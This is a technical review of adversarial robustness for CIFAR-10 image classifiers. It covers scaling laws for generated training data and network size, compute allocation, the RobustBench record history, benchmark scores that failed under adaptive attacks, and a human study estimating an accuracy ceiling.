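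Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, tried to avoid generating redundant images. Their classifier trains on an initial set until its validation accuracy stops rising. The diffusion model then generates new images, steered towards those for which the classifier's predictions are most uncertain, and training continues on the enlarged set. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this beat earlier results with 3.4 times fewer generated images and a sixth of the training iterations. On the full ImageNet, it needed 8 times fewer images and 30 percent fewer iterations.

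Whether this would help adversarial training is uncertain. The attack already pushes every training image towards a wrong answer, so deliberately difficult images may add less. The images that matter also differ between ordinary and adversarial training. When Nieth and colleagues discarded half of the real images using scores from each kind of training, the two discarded sets shared only about two thirds of their images, where chance would give half. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also used a diffusion model that had learned from a large outside collection of images. A fair test on CIFAR-10 would need a generator trained only on the 50,000 real images and steered by the uncertainty of a robust classifier under attack.

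## Scaling laws for data, model size and image quality

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a network's loss from quantities such as its size and the number of images it trains on. The comparisons so far cover a few networks and image pools at a time, and many of them change several settings at once. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a grid of networks to fit such formulas. Their estimates of how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with generated images are still the most detailed, and *Lipschitz Thinking* cited them as recently as October 2026.

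### The grid of training runs

The grid has eight WideResNets, from a WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to a WRN-82-16 with 316 million. Their training images came from seven generators. Five are the same EDM model run for 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps. The other two are PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and Discriminator Guidance (DG), which corrects a diffusion model using a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. The FID ranges from 35.54 for five-step EDM to 1.65 for DG.

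Four of the generators produced 100 million images each, for training sets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million. The other three produced 30 million each, for training sets of 5, 10 and 30 million. Training every network on every set gave 232 combinations of network, generator and number of images.

The training recipe follows Wang and colleagues, except that the batches contain no real images. The network sees almost every generated image exactly once, so increasing the number of images D also lengthens training, and the grid cannot separate their effects on robustness.

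### Loss as a sum of three terms

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas. The easiest to work with adds a term for network size, a term for data and a remainder:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

N is the number of parameters, and L is the TRADES loss on the test set under a 40-step PGD attack, so it mixes clean and robust performance. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. (This β is not the TRADES weight, and this ε is not the attack limit.)

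Lower-quality images raise E' (ε is positive), the loss that remains however large the network and the training set become. They also shrink the data term (ζ is negative), so additional images can reduce the loss by less.

A separate straight line converts loss into PGD-40 accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A reduction of 0.01 in loss is therefore worth 0.75 points. The line fits the DG runs closely, with an R² of 0.98.

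For a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained on DG images with an FID of 1.65, B' is 7.53 and E' is 0.561. The size term is 0.064 and, with 10 million images, the data term is 0.185, so the loss is 0.809 and the predicted accuracy is 65.1 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of images, and for seven-step EDM images with an FID of 6.79.

| Images seen, each once | Data term, FID 1.65 | Predicted PGD-40 accuracy, FID 1.65 (%) | Predicted PGD-40 accuracy, FID 6.79 (%) | Within the fitted range? |
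|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.314 | 55.4 | 53.6 | no, extrapolated |
| 10 million | 0.185 | 65.1 | 60.8 | yes |
| 100 million | 0.109 | 70.8 | 65.0 | yes, at the upper end |
| 1 billion | 0.064 | 74.1 | 67.5 | no, extrapolated |

Every tenfold increase in images multiplies the data term by 10^(−0.23), or 0.59. With the better images, the three increases in the table add 9.7, 5.7 and 3.4 points to predicted accuracy. AutoAttack accuracy would be about a point lower throughout. The published constants have only two or three digits, and rounding alone could shift these predictions by up to about 2 points, though it affects the differences between rows less.

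Image quality also matters more as the training set grows. Lowering the FID from 6.79 to 1.65 raises accuracy by 1.8 points with 1 million images and by 5.8 points with 100 million. By this formula, 100 million of the worse images give about the same accuracy as 10 million of the better ones.

### New images or longer training?

These gains look far too large compared with the fixed-length series. By the formula, doubling the number of images adds 2.0 points at 10 million and 1.2 points at 100 million. When Wang and colleagues doubled a pool of 1 million or more images and held training at 400 epochs, they gained 0.3 points or less.

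The difference is mostly training length, as the epoch series on a pool of 20 million images shows. Going from 400 to 800 epochs doubles the images processed from 20 to 40 million without adding any to the pool. The formula predicts a gain of 1.7 points from a doubling at that scale, and the WRN-28-10 gained 1.97. From 800 to 1,600 epochs, the predicted gain is 1.5 points and the actual gain was 1.48. In this range, reprocessing old images gave about the gain the formula predicts for new ones. Going from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs should have added about 0.75 points but added only 0.17, perhaps because of repetition or because the network is too small.

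The larger published runs show the same pattern. The next table gives predictions with D set first to the pool size and then to the total number of images processed, including real images and repeats. The predictions are one point below the PGD-40 figure, to approximate AutoAttack. They use an FID of 1.82 for the WRN-70-16 runs by Wang and colleagues and 1.74 for the last two networks, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained on a mixture of their three best image sets.

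| Network | Generated images in the pool (millions) | Images processed (millions) | Predicted from pool size (%) | Predicted from images processed (%) | Measured AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 1 | 20 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 65.54 |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 | 40 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 67.92 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 | 100 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-8 | 300 | 349 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 71.59 |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 | 500 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 73.71 |

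(The 349 million for the WRN-82-8 is an inference. It is the only sample count in the paper that matches the compute budget for that network.)

Using pool size in the formula gives a prediction 11 points too low for the smallest pool. With the number of images processed instead, predictions are never off by more than 1.6 points. The three largest runs do better than predicted, by 1.2 to 1.6 points. One likely reason is that their batches contained some real images, while those of the runs used to fit the formula contained none.

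The runs with pools of 1 and 5 million also used real images but did not beat the prediction by as much. They fall short of the 50-million run by about 1.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. This may be roughly the effect of repeating a small pool many times, although rounding and single runs make such small differences unreliable.

A better formula would have separate terms for new and repeated images. Researchers have fitted formulas like this for language models, with repeated text counting for less than new text. Nobody appears to have done this for adversarial training, where it would measure the effect of pool size much more directly.

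### When poor images cap the value of data

In the additive formula, a tenfold increase in images always removes the same fraction of the data term, even if the images are terrible. This doesn't match what happened with five-step EDM images, and including them made the fit poor. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore fitted another formula in which quality limits how much data can help:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E', \qquad E' = E + \epsilon\,\ln(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

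Its constants are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04.

The bracket contains B/D, which shrinks as images are added, and a part that depends only on image quality. With few images, B/D is much larger than the quality part, and the loss falls almost as it does in the additive formula. With very many images, B/D becomes negligible and the bracketed term approaches (Q·FID)^κ, which more images cannot reduce.

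A convenient marker for the change is the number of images at which the two parts are equal:

$$D = \frac{B}{(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}}$$

Beyond this number, even unlimited additional images can remove only 14 percent of the bracketed term.

| Images | FID | Number at which the two parts are equal | Bracketed term with unlimited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 0.3 million | 0.434 |
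| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 3.8 million | 0.251 |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 28 million | 0.161 |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 440 million | 0.088 |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 1.0 billion | 0.073 |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | 1.1 billion | 0.072 |
| DG | 1.65 | 1.3 billion | 0.069 |

The table, calculated from the published constants, shows why the additive formula fails for the worst images. Even the smallest training set, at 5 million images, is far past the point where more five-step images help much. Increasing their number from 5 to 30 million should add only about 0.4 points. At an FID of 6.79, the crossover falls inside the tested range, so the runs on up to 100 million seven-step images show the flattening directly.

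For the best images, the crossover is extrapolated to more than ten times the largest set in the grid. It is also very sensitive to κ, which the paper gives to one digit. The crossover for DG would be about 0.5 billion images if κ were 0.55, and almost 4 billion if κ were 0.65. It is safe to conclude that quality had not yet become the main limit for sets of 100 million images with an FID below 2.

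The two formulas give similar predictions within the tested range but diverge beyond it. For a WRN-70-16 and 100 million DG images, the additive formula predicts 70.8 percent and the formula with the quality cap predicts 70.3. With unlimited DG images, the same network would reach 78.9 percent by the additive formula and 74.4 by the capped one. At an FID of 6.79, going from 100 million to 1 billion images adds 2.5 points by the additive formula and 0.6 by the capped one.

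There is some evidence that the cap is too low. The formula gives a PGD-40 accuracy of 74.5 percent for a WRN-94-16 trained on unlimited images of the quality that Bartoldson and colleagues used. After 500 million samples, their network scored 73.71 percent under AutoAttack, which corresponds to a PGD-40 accuracy of about 74.7 percent, slightly above the cap. Either the real images in its training batches or the rounding of the formula's constants could explain this.

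### Dividing compute between the network and the images

A fixed amount of compute can train a large network on few images or a small one on many. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

Adversarial training is expensive by this measure. An ordinary training step costs about three forward passes through the network, one to compute the output and the equivalent of two for the gradients. With TRADES and ten PGD steps, the cost rises to 27:

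- 20 for the attack, which needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the image at each of the ten steps
- 1 for the output on the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison
- 2 for the outputs on the clean and attacked images in the TRADES loss
- 4 for the gradients of that loss, which cover twice as many images as usual

For the WideResNets in the grid, Bartoldson and colleagues found that total training compute C is very close to 7,822 × N × D, with an error of at most 1 percent. (The familiar rule for language models is 6 × N × D. A convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image, which accounts for most of the difference.)

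Minimising the additive formula for a given C leads to the compute-optimal size and number of images:

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Since α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half. The best way to use ten times the compute is therefore to make the network about three times as large and train it on about three times as many images.

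Bartoldson and colleagues made the remaining fit of the three without a formula for the loss in terms of N and D. For each image set, they plotted all the training curves against compute, C, and traced the lowest loss at each compute level. They then fitted power laws to the network sizes and image counts at those points. For PFGM++ images, the optimal network size grows as C^0.56 and the optimal number of images as C^0.43. For five-step EDM images, the exponents are 0.73 and 0.27. With ten times the compute, the optimal network for the EDM images would be 5.4 times as large, but the optimal number of images would be only 1.9 times as large, because adding more bad images is a poor use of compute.

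### Three tests of the allocation

All three fits imply that Wang and colleagues set their record with too large a network and too few images. Their WRN-70-16 processed 100 million images, which took about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs. For that amount of compute and DG images, the rounded constants of the additive formula give an optimum of 93 million parameters and 287 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues chose a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters.

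The network reaches 71.59 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.90 points above the older record. The formula predicts a gain of about 0.5 points, including the benefit of slightly better images. The difference of about 0.4 points is fairly small given the noise of single runs. The network's deep, narrow shape may also have helped, which the formula does not account for because it is based on parameter count.

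Solving the formula for compute, with the published constants, gives an estimate that the old record could have been matched with about 23 percent less compute than it used. In practice, Bartoldson and colleagues matched it with 20 percent less.

Their second test used no real images. A network trained once on each of 300 million generated images, 100 million from each of the three best sets, reached 71.7 percent. Neither repeating images nor including real photographs in the batches is therefore necessary to pass 70 percent.

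The largest run used a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples, and reached 73.71 percent. One image in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, and the rest came from a pool of 300 million generated images. RobustBench gives the same pool size for the WRN-82-8.

Using about 6.6 times as much compute produced the 2.12-point gain between those two networks, compared with the 2.4 points predicted by the additive formula. For the larger budget, the same formula predicts that a somewhat smaller network would have been optimal, with about 240 million parameters and 770 million images. The envelope fit predicts larger optimal networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues chose sizes between the optimal sizes predicted by at least two fits.

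The optimum is fairly flat. Halving the network's size requires only about 10 percent more training compute, provided that it trains on about 2.2 times as many images, and the smaller network is useful for anyone who has to run it after training.

### How far to trust the fits

The tests above are encouraging because two of the networks processed far more images than any run in the grid. But they check the formulas at only about seven times the compute of the old record. Much larger extrapolations depend on which formula one chooses. At 10^25 FLOPs, about 40,000 times the largest run in the grid, the predicted losses with PFGM++ images are:

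| Fit | Loss | Corresponding PGD-40 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 88 |
| Additive formula | 0.61 | 80 |
| Formula with quality cap | 0.63 | 79 |

The envelope fit is much more optimistic than the other two because it is a plain power law with no constant term, so its predicted loss falls towards zero. The other two fits each include a constant for the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and the predicted ceiling near 90 percent comes from extrapolating to that limit. Their close agreement is weaker support for the ceiling than it appears, because they share most of their structure and data.

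Another weakness is that the fit excludes the runs with small networks on large sets. This hardly matters for a WRN-70-16 and DG images, because including those runs when fitting the additive constants changes the predictions between 1 million and 1 billion images by only about 0.2 points. It matters more for small networks, because the formula puts the WRN-70-16 about 2.9 points ahead of a WRN-28-10 at every number of images and so cannot represent a small network that stops improving early.

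Bartoldson and colleagues give no error bars for the constants. They report 238 training runs in total, and the grid has 232 combinations, so almost every point comes from a single run. They did test the additive fit's predictions on two image sets left out of the fit, six-step EDM and PFGM++. Six-step EDM is the harder test because its FID of 14.26 is well outside the range of the good image sets.

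The constants also apply to only one training recipe, and a better recipe can raise accuracy without more images. Wang and colleagues' best WRN-28-10 reaches 67.31 percent with 20 million generated images. RobustBench lists another WRN-28-10 that uses the same number but trains with a modified Kullback–Leibler loss, and it reaches 67.73 percent. Huang and colleagues added an extra training signal from the diffusion model's features to the same recipe, which has a similar effect. Bartoldson's public code, *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), includes the fitting procedure, so other researchers could refit the constants for a new recipe if they had enough compute for the training runs.

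### More compute without more images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more pessimistic estimate. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks and varied the size of the WideResNet, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the number of epochs. Some of the networks also trained on 1 million DDPM images from Gowal and colleagues. They sorted the runs into 19 bins by compute, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted

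$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

with an R² of 0.76. (The constant must assume a larger unit than single FLOPs, because otherwise the formula would give nearly 80 percent for their largest runs, and their best network reached 60.14.)

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute raises accuracy from 60 to 61.4 percent. The additive formula predicts a gain of 3.6 points from a tenfold increase in compute, starting from that of the largest of these runs, roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOPs.

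The gap probably exists mainly because Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than 1 million generated images. They used additional compute for larger networks, stronger attacks and longer training on the same images, whereas Bartoldson's grid added new images along with the compute. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that networks gained more from compute when they were trained with generated images. When they trained a separate model to predict a network's robustness from its settings, the three most important inputs were the loss, the number of parameters and the use of generated images.

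Their power law has already failed as a forecast. Taken literally, it requires about 10 million times more compute to get from 60.14 to 70.69 percent. The exponent has only one significant digit, but even a value of 0.015 would imply a factor of nearly 50,000. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69 percent with the same WRN-70-16 architecture and about five times the compute of the largest setting in the study, by using better images and a better recipe.

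Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier results. With the settings that Gowal and colleagues describe for a WRN-70-16 and 1 million images, they got 59.92 percent instead of 63.58. They rebuilt the training code from scratch and could not find the cause. This 3.7-point difference is larger than most of the effects in this field, so the low accuracies in their fit may partly reflect the implementation. It is also a reason for caution when comparing results between research groups, including in the comparisons above.

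Both groups nevertheless conclude that compute alone will not solve the problem, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes the vision results the same way. Bhavya Kailkhura co-wrote both groups' papers, so the groups are not entirely independent.

### Data and model size outside CIFAR-10

The fitted constants apply to one small dataset and one family of networks. Large-scale adversarial training also helps on ImageNet, where Wang et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points with a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of images. But they scaled up the network and the data together, and the images were not generated, so the result doesn't show whether the same exponents hold.

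Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two across 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. On average, a tenfold increase in training data lowered attack success by 3.16 percentage points.

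Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between data and model size across the 36 models. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both in one formula, ten times more data lowered attack success by only 0.46 points, and ten times more parameters by 12.53. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers attack success by about 2 points, compared with 13 when model size is ignored.

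These figures are weak evidence about generated images on CIFAR-10. The attacks used visible masks, colour shifts, corruptions and style changes, without gradients or a limit on the size of the change. Most of the models had no adversarial training, and they differed in architecture, training method and data quality. For instance, the self-supervised DINOv2 models were trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had the lowest attack success, while some models trained on billions of images did worse.

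Bartoldson's grid avoids this confusion because it includes every combination of network size and number of training images. Separating the effects of pool size and training length would require a second grid, in which the pool grows while the number of images processed stays fixed.

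## The plateau near 70 percent and the estimated ceiling

The fitted formulas predict that accuracy will keep rising well past 70 percent as networks and image sets grow. Published results have risen slowly. The first network passed 70 percent in February 2023, accuracy did not rise another three points until 2024, and the main leaderboard has shown no progress since.

### The record series

The table gives the successive records on RobustBench for networks that trained without outside photographs.

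| Date | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Network | Generated images in the pool | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 57.14 | WRN-70-16 | none | – |
| March 2021 | 64.58 | WRN-106-16 | 1 million | generated images, deeper network |
| 2021 | 66.10 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | more images |
| February 2023 | 70.69 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | better image generator |
| August 2023 | 71.07 | modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million | architecture |
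| 2024 | 71.59 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | smaller network, more images |
| 2024 | 73.71 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | larger network, more compute |

Wang and colleagues made the largest gain since March 2021, 4.59 points over the previous record, with half as many images, the same architecture and the same 2,000 epochs. Most of that gain must come from the better generator, and some from the training recipe. The last gain, to 73.71 percent, came from 500 million training samples and about seven times the compute of the 70.69 percent network.

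No new loss or activation function has set a record in this series. A modified Kullback–Leibler loss improved the best WRN-28-10 result by 0.42 points. A 2021 network with a learnable activation function, trained on about 6 million generated images, reached only 61.55 percent.

Outside photographs outperformed generated images for longer than the table suggests. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 66.56 percent with outside photographs in March 2021, and no network on the leaderboard beat that with generated images until February 2023.

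The additive formula predicts slow further progress. With images of the best available quality, increasing compute tenfold from that of the 73.71 percent network should add about 2.4 points, and the next tenfold increase about 1.8. The plateau is this gradual slowdown, and nothing in the formula changes at 70 percent.

### Higher scores that did not hold up

The highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28 percent, from a 2024 method, MeanSparse. After adversarial training, it adds an operation that suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average. AutoAttack relies mostly on gradients, and an operation like this can make the gradients misleading without making the network much harder to fool.

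An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, can avoid this problem. The one used here replaces the added operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The leaderboard lists the resulting accuracy as the best known value.

| Dataset and base network | Base network (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
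| CIFAR-10, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, including the one on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, the gain disappears and the network ends up slightly or clearly below the one it started from. Something similar happened in 2021 to a defence based on differential equations. Its score of 71.28 percent under AutoAttack would have passed 70 percent more than a year before Wang and colleagues did, but it fell to 64.20 percent when attacks computed on a related network were added.

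The uncorrected scores still appear in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveyed the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in this category and named the MeanSparse network the most robust, at 75.28 percent. The average clean accuracy it reports for the ten most robust networks, 93.65 percent, is also correct only if the list includes the 2021 defence at its uncorrected score.

Other recent figures do not exceed 73.71 percent either. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares defences under AutoAttack and includes a 2024 result of 73.05 percent. Two leaderboard entries from 2024 combine a robust network with an ordinary one to make fewer mistakes on unaltered images. They reach about 95.2 percent clean accuracy, 1.5 points more than the record network, but 69.71 and 68.06 percent robust accuracy.

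### A limit or less effort?

None of the 98 networks dates from after 2024. According to the publication dates on the leaderboard in April 2026, 18 are from 2019, 25 from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 4 from 2023 and 10 from 2024. Four of the ten from 2024 modify or combine existing networks.

Interest began to fade before anyone reached 70 percent, which suggests other causes. *Position* (2025), a paper about security research on language models, says that the field has shifted towards those models. It also describes progress on small image perturbations as slow and attributes this partly to weak evaluations.

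The leaderboard is an imperfect measure of effort because it omits some published work, such as the 2026 training method of Huang and colleagues. A paper that nobody has submitted to the leaderboard could report a result above 73.71 percent, although no such result is widely known.

The record run took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, or roughly 39 days on one modern data-centre GPU at its theoretical speed. Ten times as much compute would take a little over one GPU-year, and a hundred times as much would take about eleven. Real training is several times slower than the theoretical speed, but a large laboratory could easily afford either experiment. The additive formula predicts about 78 percent accuracy for the larger one.

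The halt at 73.71 percent is therefore probably due more to a lack of attempts than to a limit. Returns on compute are still slow, which probably discourages people from trying. Using ten times the compute to gain two or three points on 32-by-32-pixel images is hard to justify when the same GPUs could do something else.

### The ceilings in the formulas

A ceiling on accuracy follows from the formulas if the network and the training set can grow without limit. In the additive formula, the terms for network size and data then vanish, which leaves only the remainder E'. For the best images that Bartoldson and colleagues used, with an FID of 1.65, this is 0.561, and the straight line that converts loss into accuracy gives

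$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.561 = 0.837$$

With a perfect generator, which would have an FID of 0, the remaining loss would be 0.48 and the accuracy 89.8 percent, so the predicted plateau is near 90 percent.

The same calculation with the other published constants gives somewhat different ceilings. In the formula with the quality cap, part of the data term also remains when the generator is imperfect.

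| Fit | Ceiling with images of FID 1.65 (%) | Ceiling with perfect images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive formula | 83.7 | 89.8 |
| Additive formula, small networks on large sets included | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| Formula with quality cap | 78.7 | 86.8 |

These are PGD-40 accuracies, so the AutoAttack ceilings would be about a point lower. For today's generators, the estimated ceilings range from about 78 to 83 percent under AutoAttack. The 78 percent estimate may be too low, since the record network already slightly exceeds what the capped formula allows for its size.

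The estimates for perfect images are less certain because nobody has trained on a large set with an FID below 1.65. They also rely on extending the conversion line to losses far below the measured ones. The additive formula gives a loss of about 0.73 for the best run in the grid, while the ceiling assumes that the line still holds at 0.48. The line can't hold at every loss, because it exceeds 100 percent at losses below 0.34. If it starts to flatten before the loss falls to 0.48, the true ceiling is below 90 percent.

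Formulas with a ceiling fit the grid data well, but their estimates of the ceiling differ by several points. The envelope fit, the plain power law described earlier, has no ceiling, so the grid doesn't prove that one exists.

### Reaching human level with 10^30 operations

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is 700 million times the compute of the record run, and they estimate it would take 25,000 GPUs about 3,000 years.

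With perfect images, the additive formula predicts that the best use of 10^30 FLOPs is to train a network of about 2.8 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images. Its predicted PGD-40 accuracy is 88.7 percent, about 1.05 points below the ceiling before rounding. The human figure, explained below, is 90.46 percent. This is slightly above the ceiling, so with the published constants the curve never reaches the human figure. The estimate must therefore be for coming close to human performance.

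Near the ceiling, small gains in accuracy require far more compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 24 percent of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 370 times more compute. Getting within 2 points of the ceiling would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOPs, about 240 times less than the 10^30 needed to get within 1.05 points. Under the capped formula, a network trained on perfect images never exceeds 86.8 percent, however much compute is used.

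The 10^30 figure is best read as an illustration of how badly this training method scales near its limit. A more useful prediction is that, with perfect images, the compute of the record run should give about 78 percent, between four and five points more than the formula predicts with the best images available. Achieving the same improvement through compute alone would take nearly 200 times as much compute.

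Debenedetti and colleagues' power law failed, which is another reason not to take the figure as a forecast. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves conclude from it that progress needs more efficient training methods and better architectures, not just larger runs.

### The human study

To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people labelled the attacked version of each image, rated their confidence as low or high, and later did the same for the clean versions. They worked at home in batches of 100 over several days, so they had plenty of time for each image. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

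The three people correctly classified an average of about 1,675 attacked images, or 64 percent. GPT-4 correctly classified 1,160, or 44 percent. Each person's accuracy was at least 21 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and the average drop was 25 points.

To get a score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network had withstood the attack:

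$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

This assumption is generous, and the paper presents the result as an upper bound. If people mislabelled 3 percent of the 7,371 images, the human average would fall by 2.2 points, to about 88 percent. GPT-4's score, calculated in the same way, is 85.31 percent.

Roughly 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would also be there without any attack, since the raters got only about 89 percent of the clean versions right. These images are harder than average because they include about 632 that the network misclassifies even without any alteration. AutoAttack normally skips images that are already misclassified, so the raters may have seen those 632 in their original form both times.

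### Valid and invalid images

Some images no longer show the class on their label after an attack. For instance, one test image of a horse looks like a dog to most people once attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid because it makes little sense to count "dog" as a wrong answer.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

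Removing the invalid images leaves a test set of 9,273 images. The network's score rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent, and the human average rises to 96.46 percent. The gap between them hardly changes, going from 16.75 to 16.97 points, so invalid images explain almost none of it, though they do explain part of the network's shortfall from 100 percent.

Both new scores are higher partly because the raters examined only images on which the network had failed. Removing images from that group could only raise the network's score. Some of the 7,371 images on which it succeeded might also be invalid. If 3 percent of them were, removing those too would lower the network's score to about 79 percent, so this bias is probably small.

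The number 727 also depends on how many people took part. One confident correct answer makes an image valid, so a larger group of raters would usually find fewer invalid images. The invalid images make up 7.27 percent of the test set, which is lower than the paper's "roughly 10 percent" for average human error. A network that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.73 percent on the original test.

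Applying the smaller test set to other networks is also a problem because AutoAttack produces different images for each network. An image that becomes ambiguous when the attack targets a very robust network might stay clear when it targets a weaker one, and would then be a fair test of the weaker network.

### How well the human result supports a ceiling

The human average of 90.46 percent is close to the formula's ceiling of 89.8 percent, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasonable choices can lower the ceiling to 86.8 percent and move the human figure by two points or more. The two figures also measure different things. The human figure is people's accuracy on images made to attack a particular network, while the ceiling is the accuracy of an imaginary network under attacks on itself.

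The images were also made to fool the network, and images made to fool people would presumably do so more often. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their figures indicate how visible the correct class remains, not how people would perform under an attack aimed at them. True human robustness at 8/255 could therefore be well below 90 percent.

All three raters belonged to the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which should have raised their scores, but they also knew the images had been attacked, which could have affected their answers in either direction. The paper argues that the ten classes are distinct enough for people to need little training. To address the small number of raters, it offers some of the images as a public online quiz. No replication of the human result seems to have appeared.

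Other research supports the finding that small changes to an image can mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others, which found that people are easier to fool when the attack targets an adversarially trained network. If this holds for CIFAR-10, the share of invalid images could grow as networks improve, which would lower the ceiling.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that people at a lecture labelled images changed by at most 8/255 as the attack's target class. The demonstration was informal, people chose from a short list of classes, and the note's main purpose is to support a disputed defence.

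Researchers had already questioned the standard attack strength before the human study, in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). In human trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised that an image had been altered more than 80 percent of the time at 8/255. The changes are thus often visible, although adversarial examples are usually described as imperceptible. But if people can see that a picture of a frog has been altered and still call it a frog, the network's mistake is still a real error.

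People and networks share only some of their failures. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two classes. The classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than the majority choice of other participants did. The images were designed to exaggerate disagreement, so the result does not show how often people and networks share failures under ordinary attacks. However, the CIFAR-10 study also suggests that the overlap is limited, since people correctly labelled almost two thirds of the images that had fooled the network.

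A classifier could in principle correctly label an image that misleads every person, by picking up traces of the original object that people can't see. A hard limit arises only where an altered image lies within 8/255 of realistic images from two classes, because no classifier can then give the right answer for both. The human study does not test for such overlaps.

Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks like a cross between a horse and a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, even though this attack is weaker than AutoAttack. The network is still trained to classify the image as a horse. They suggest removing such images from training too, but did not test whether this raises accuracy. If it does, part of the fitted ceiling comes from the training method rather than the test.
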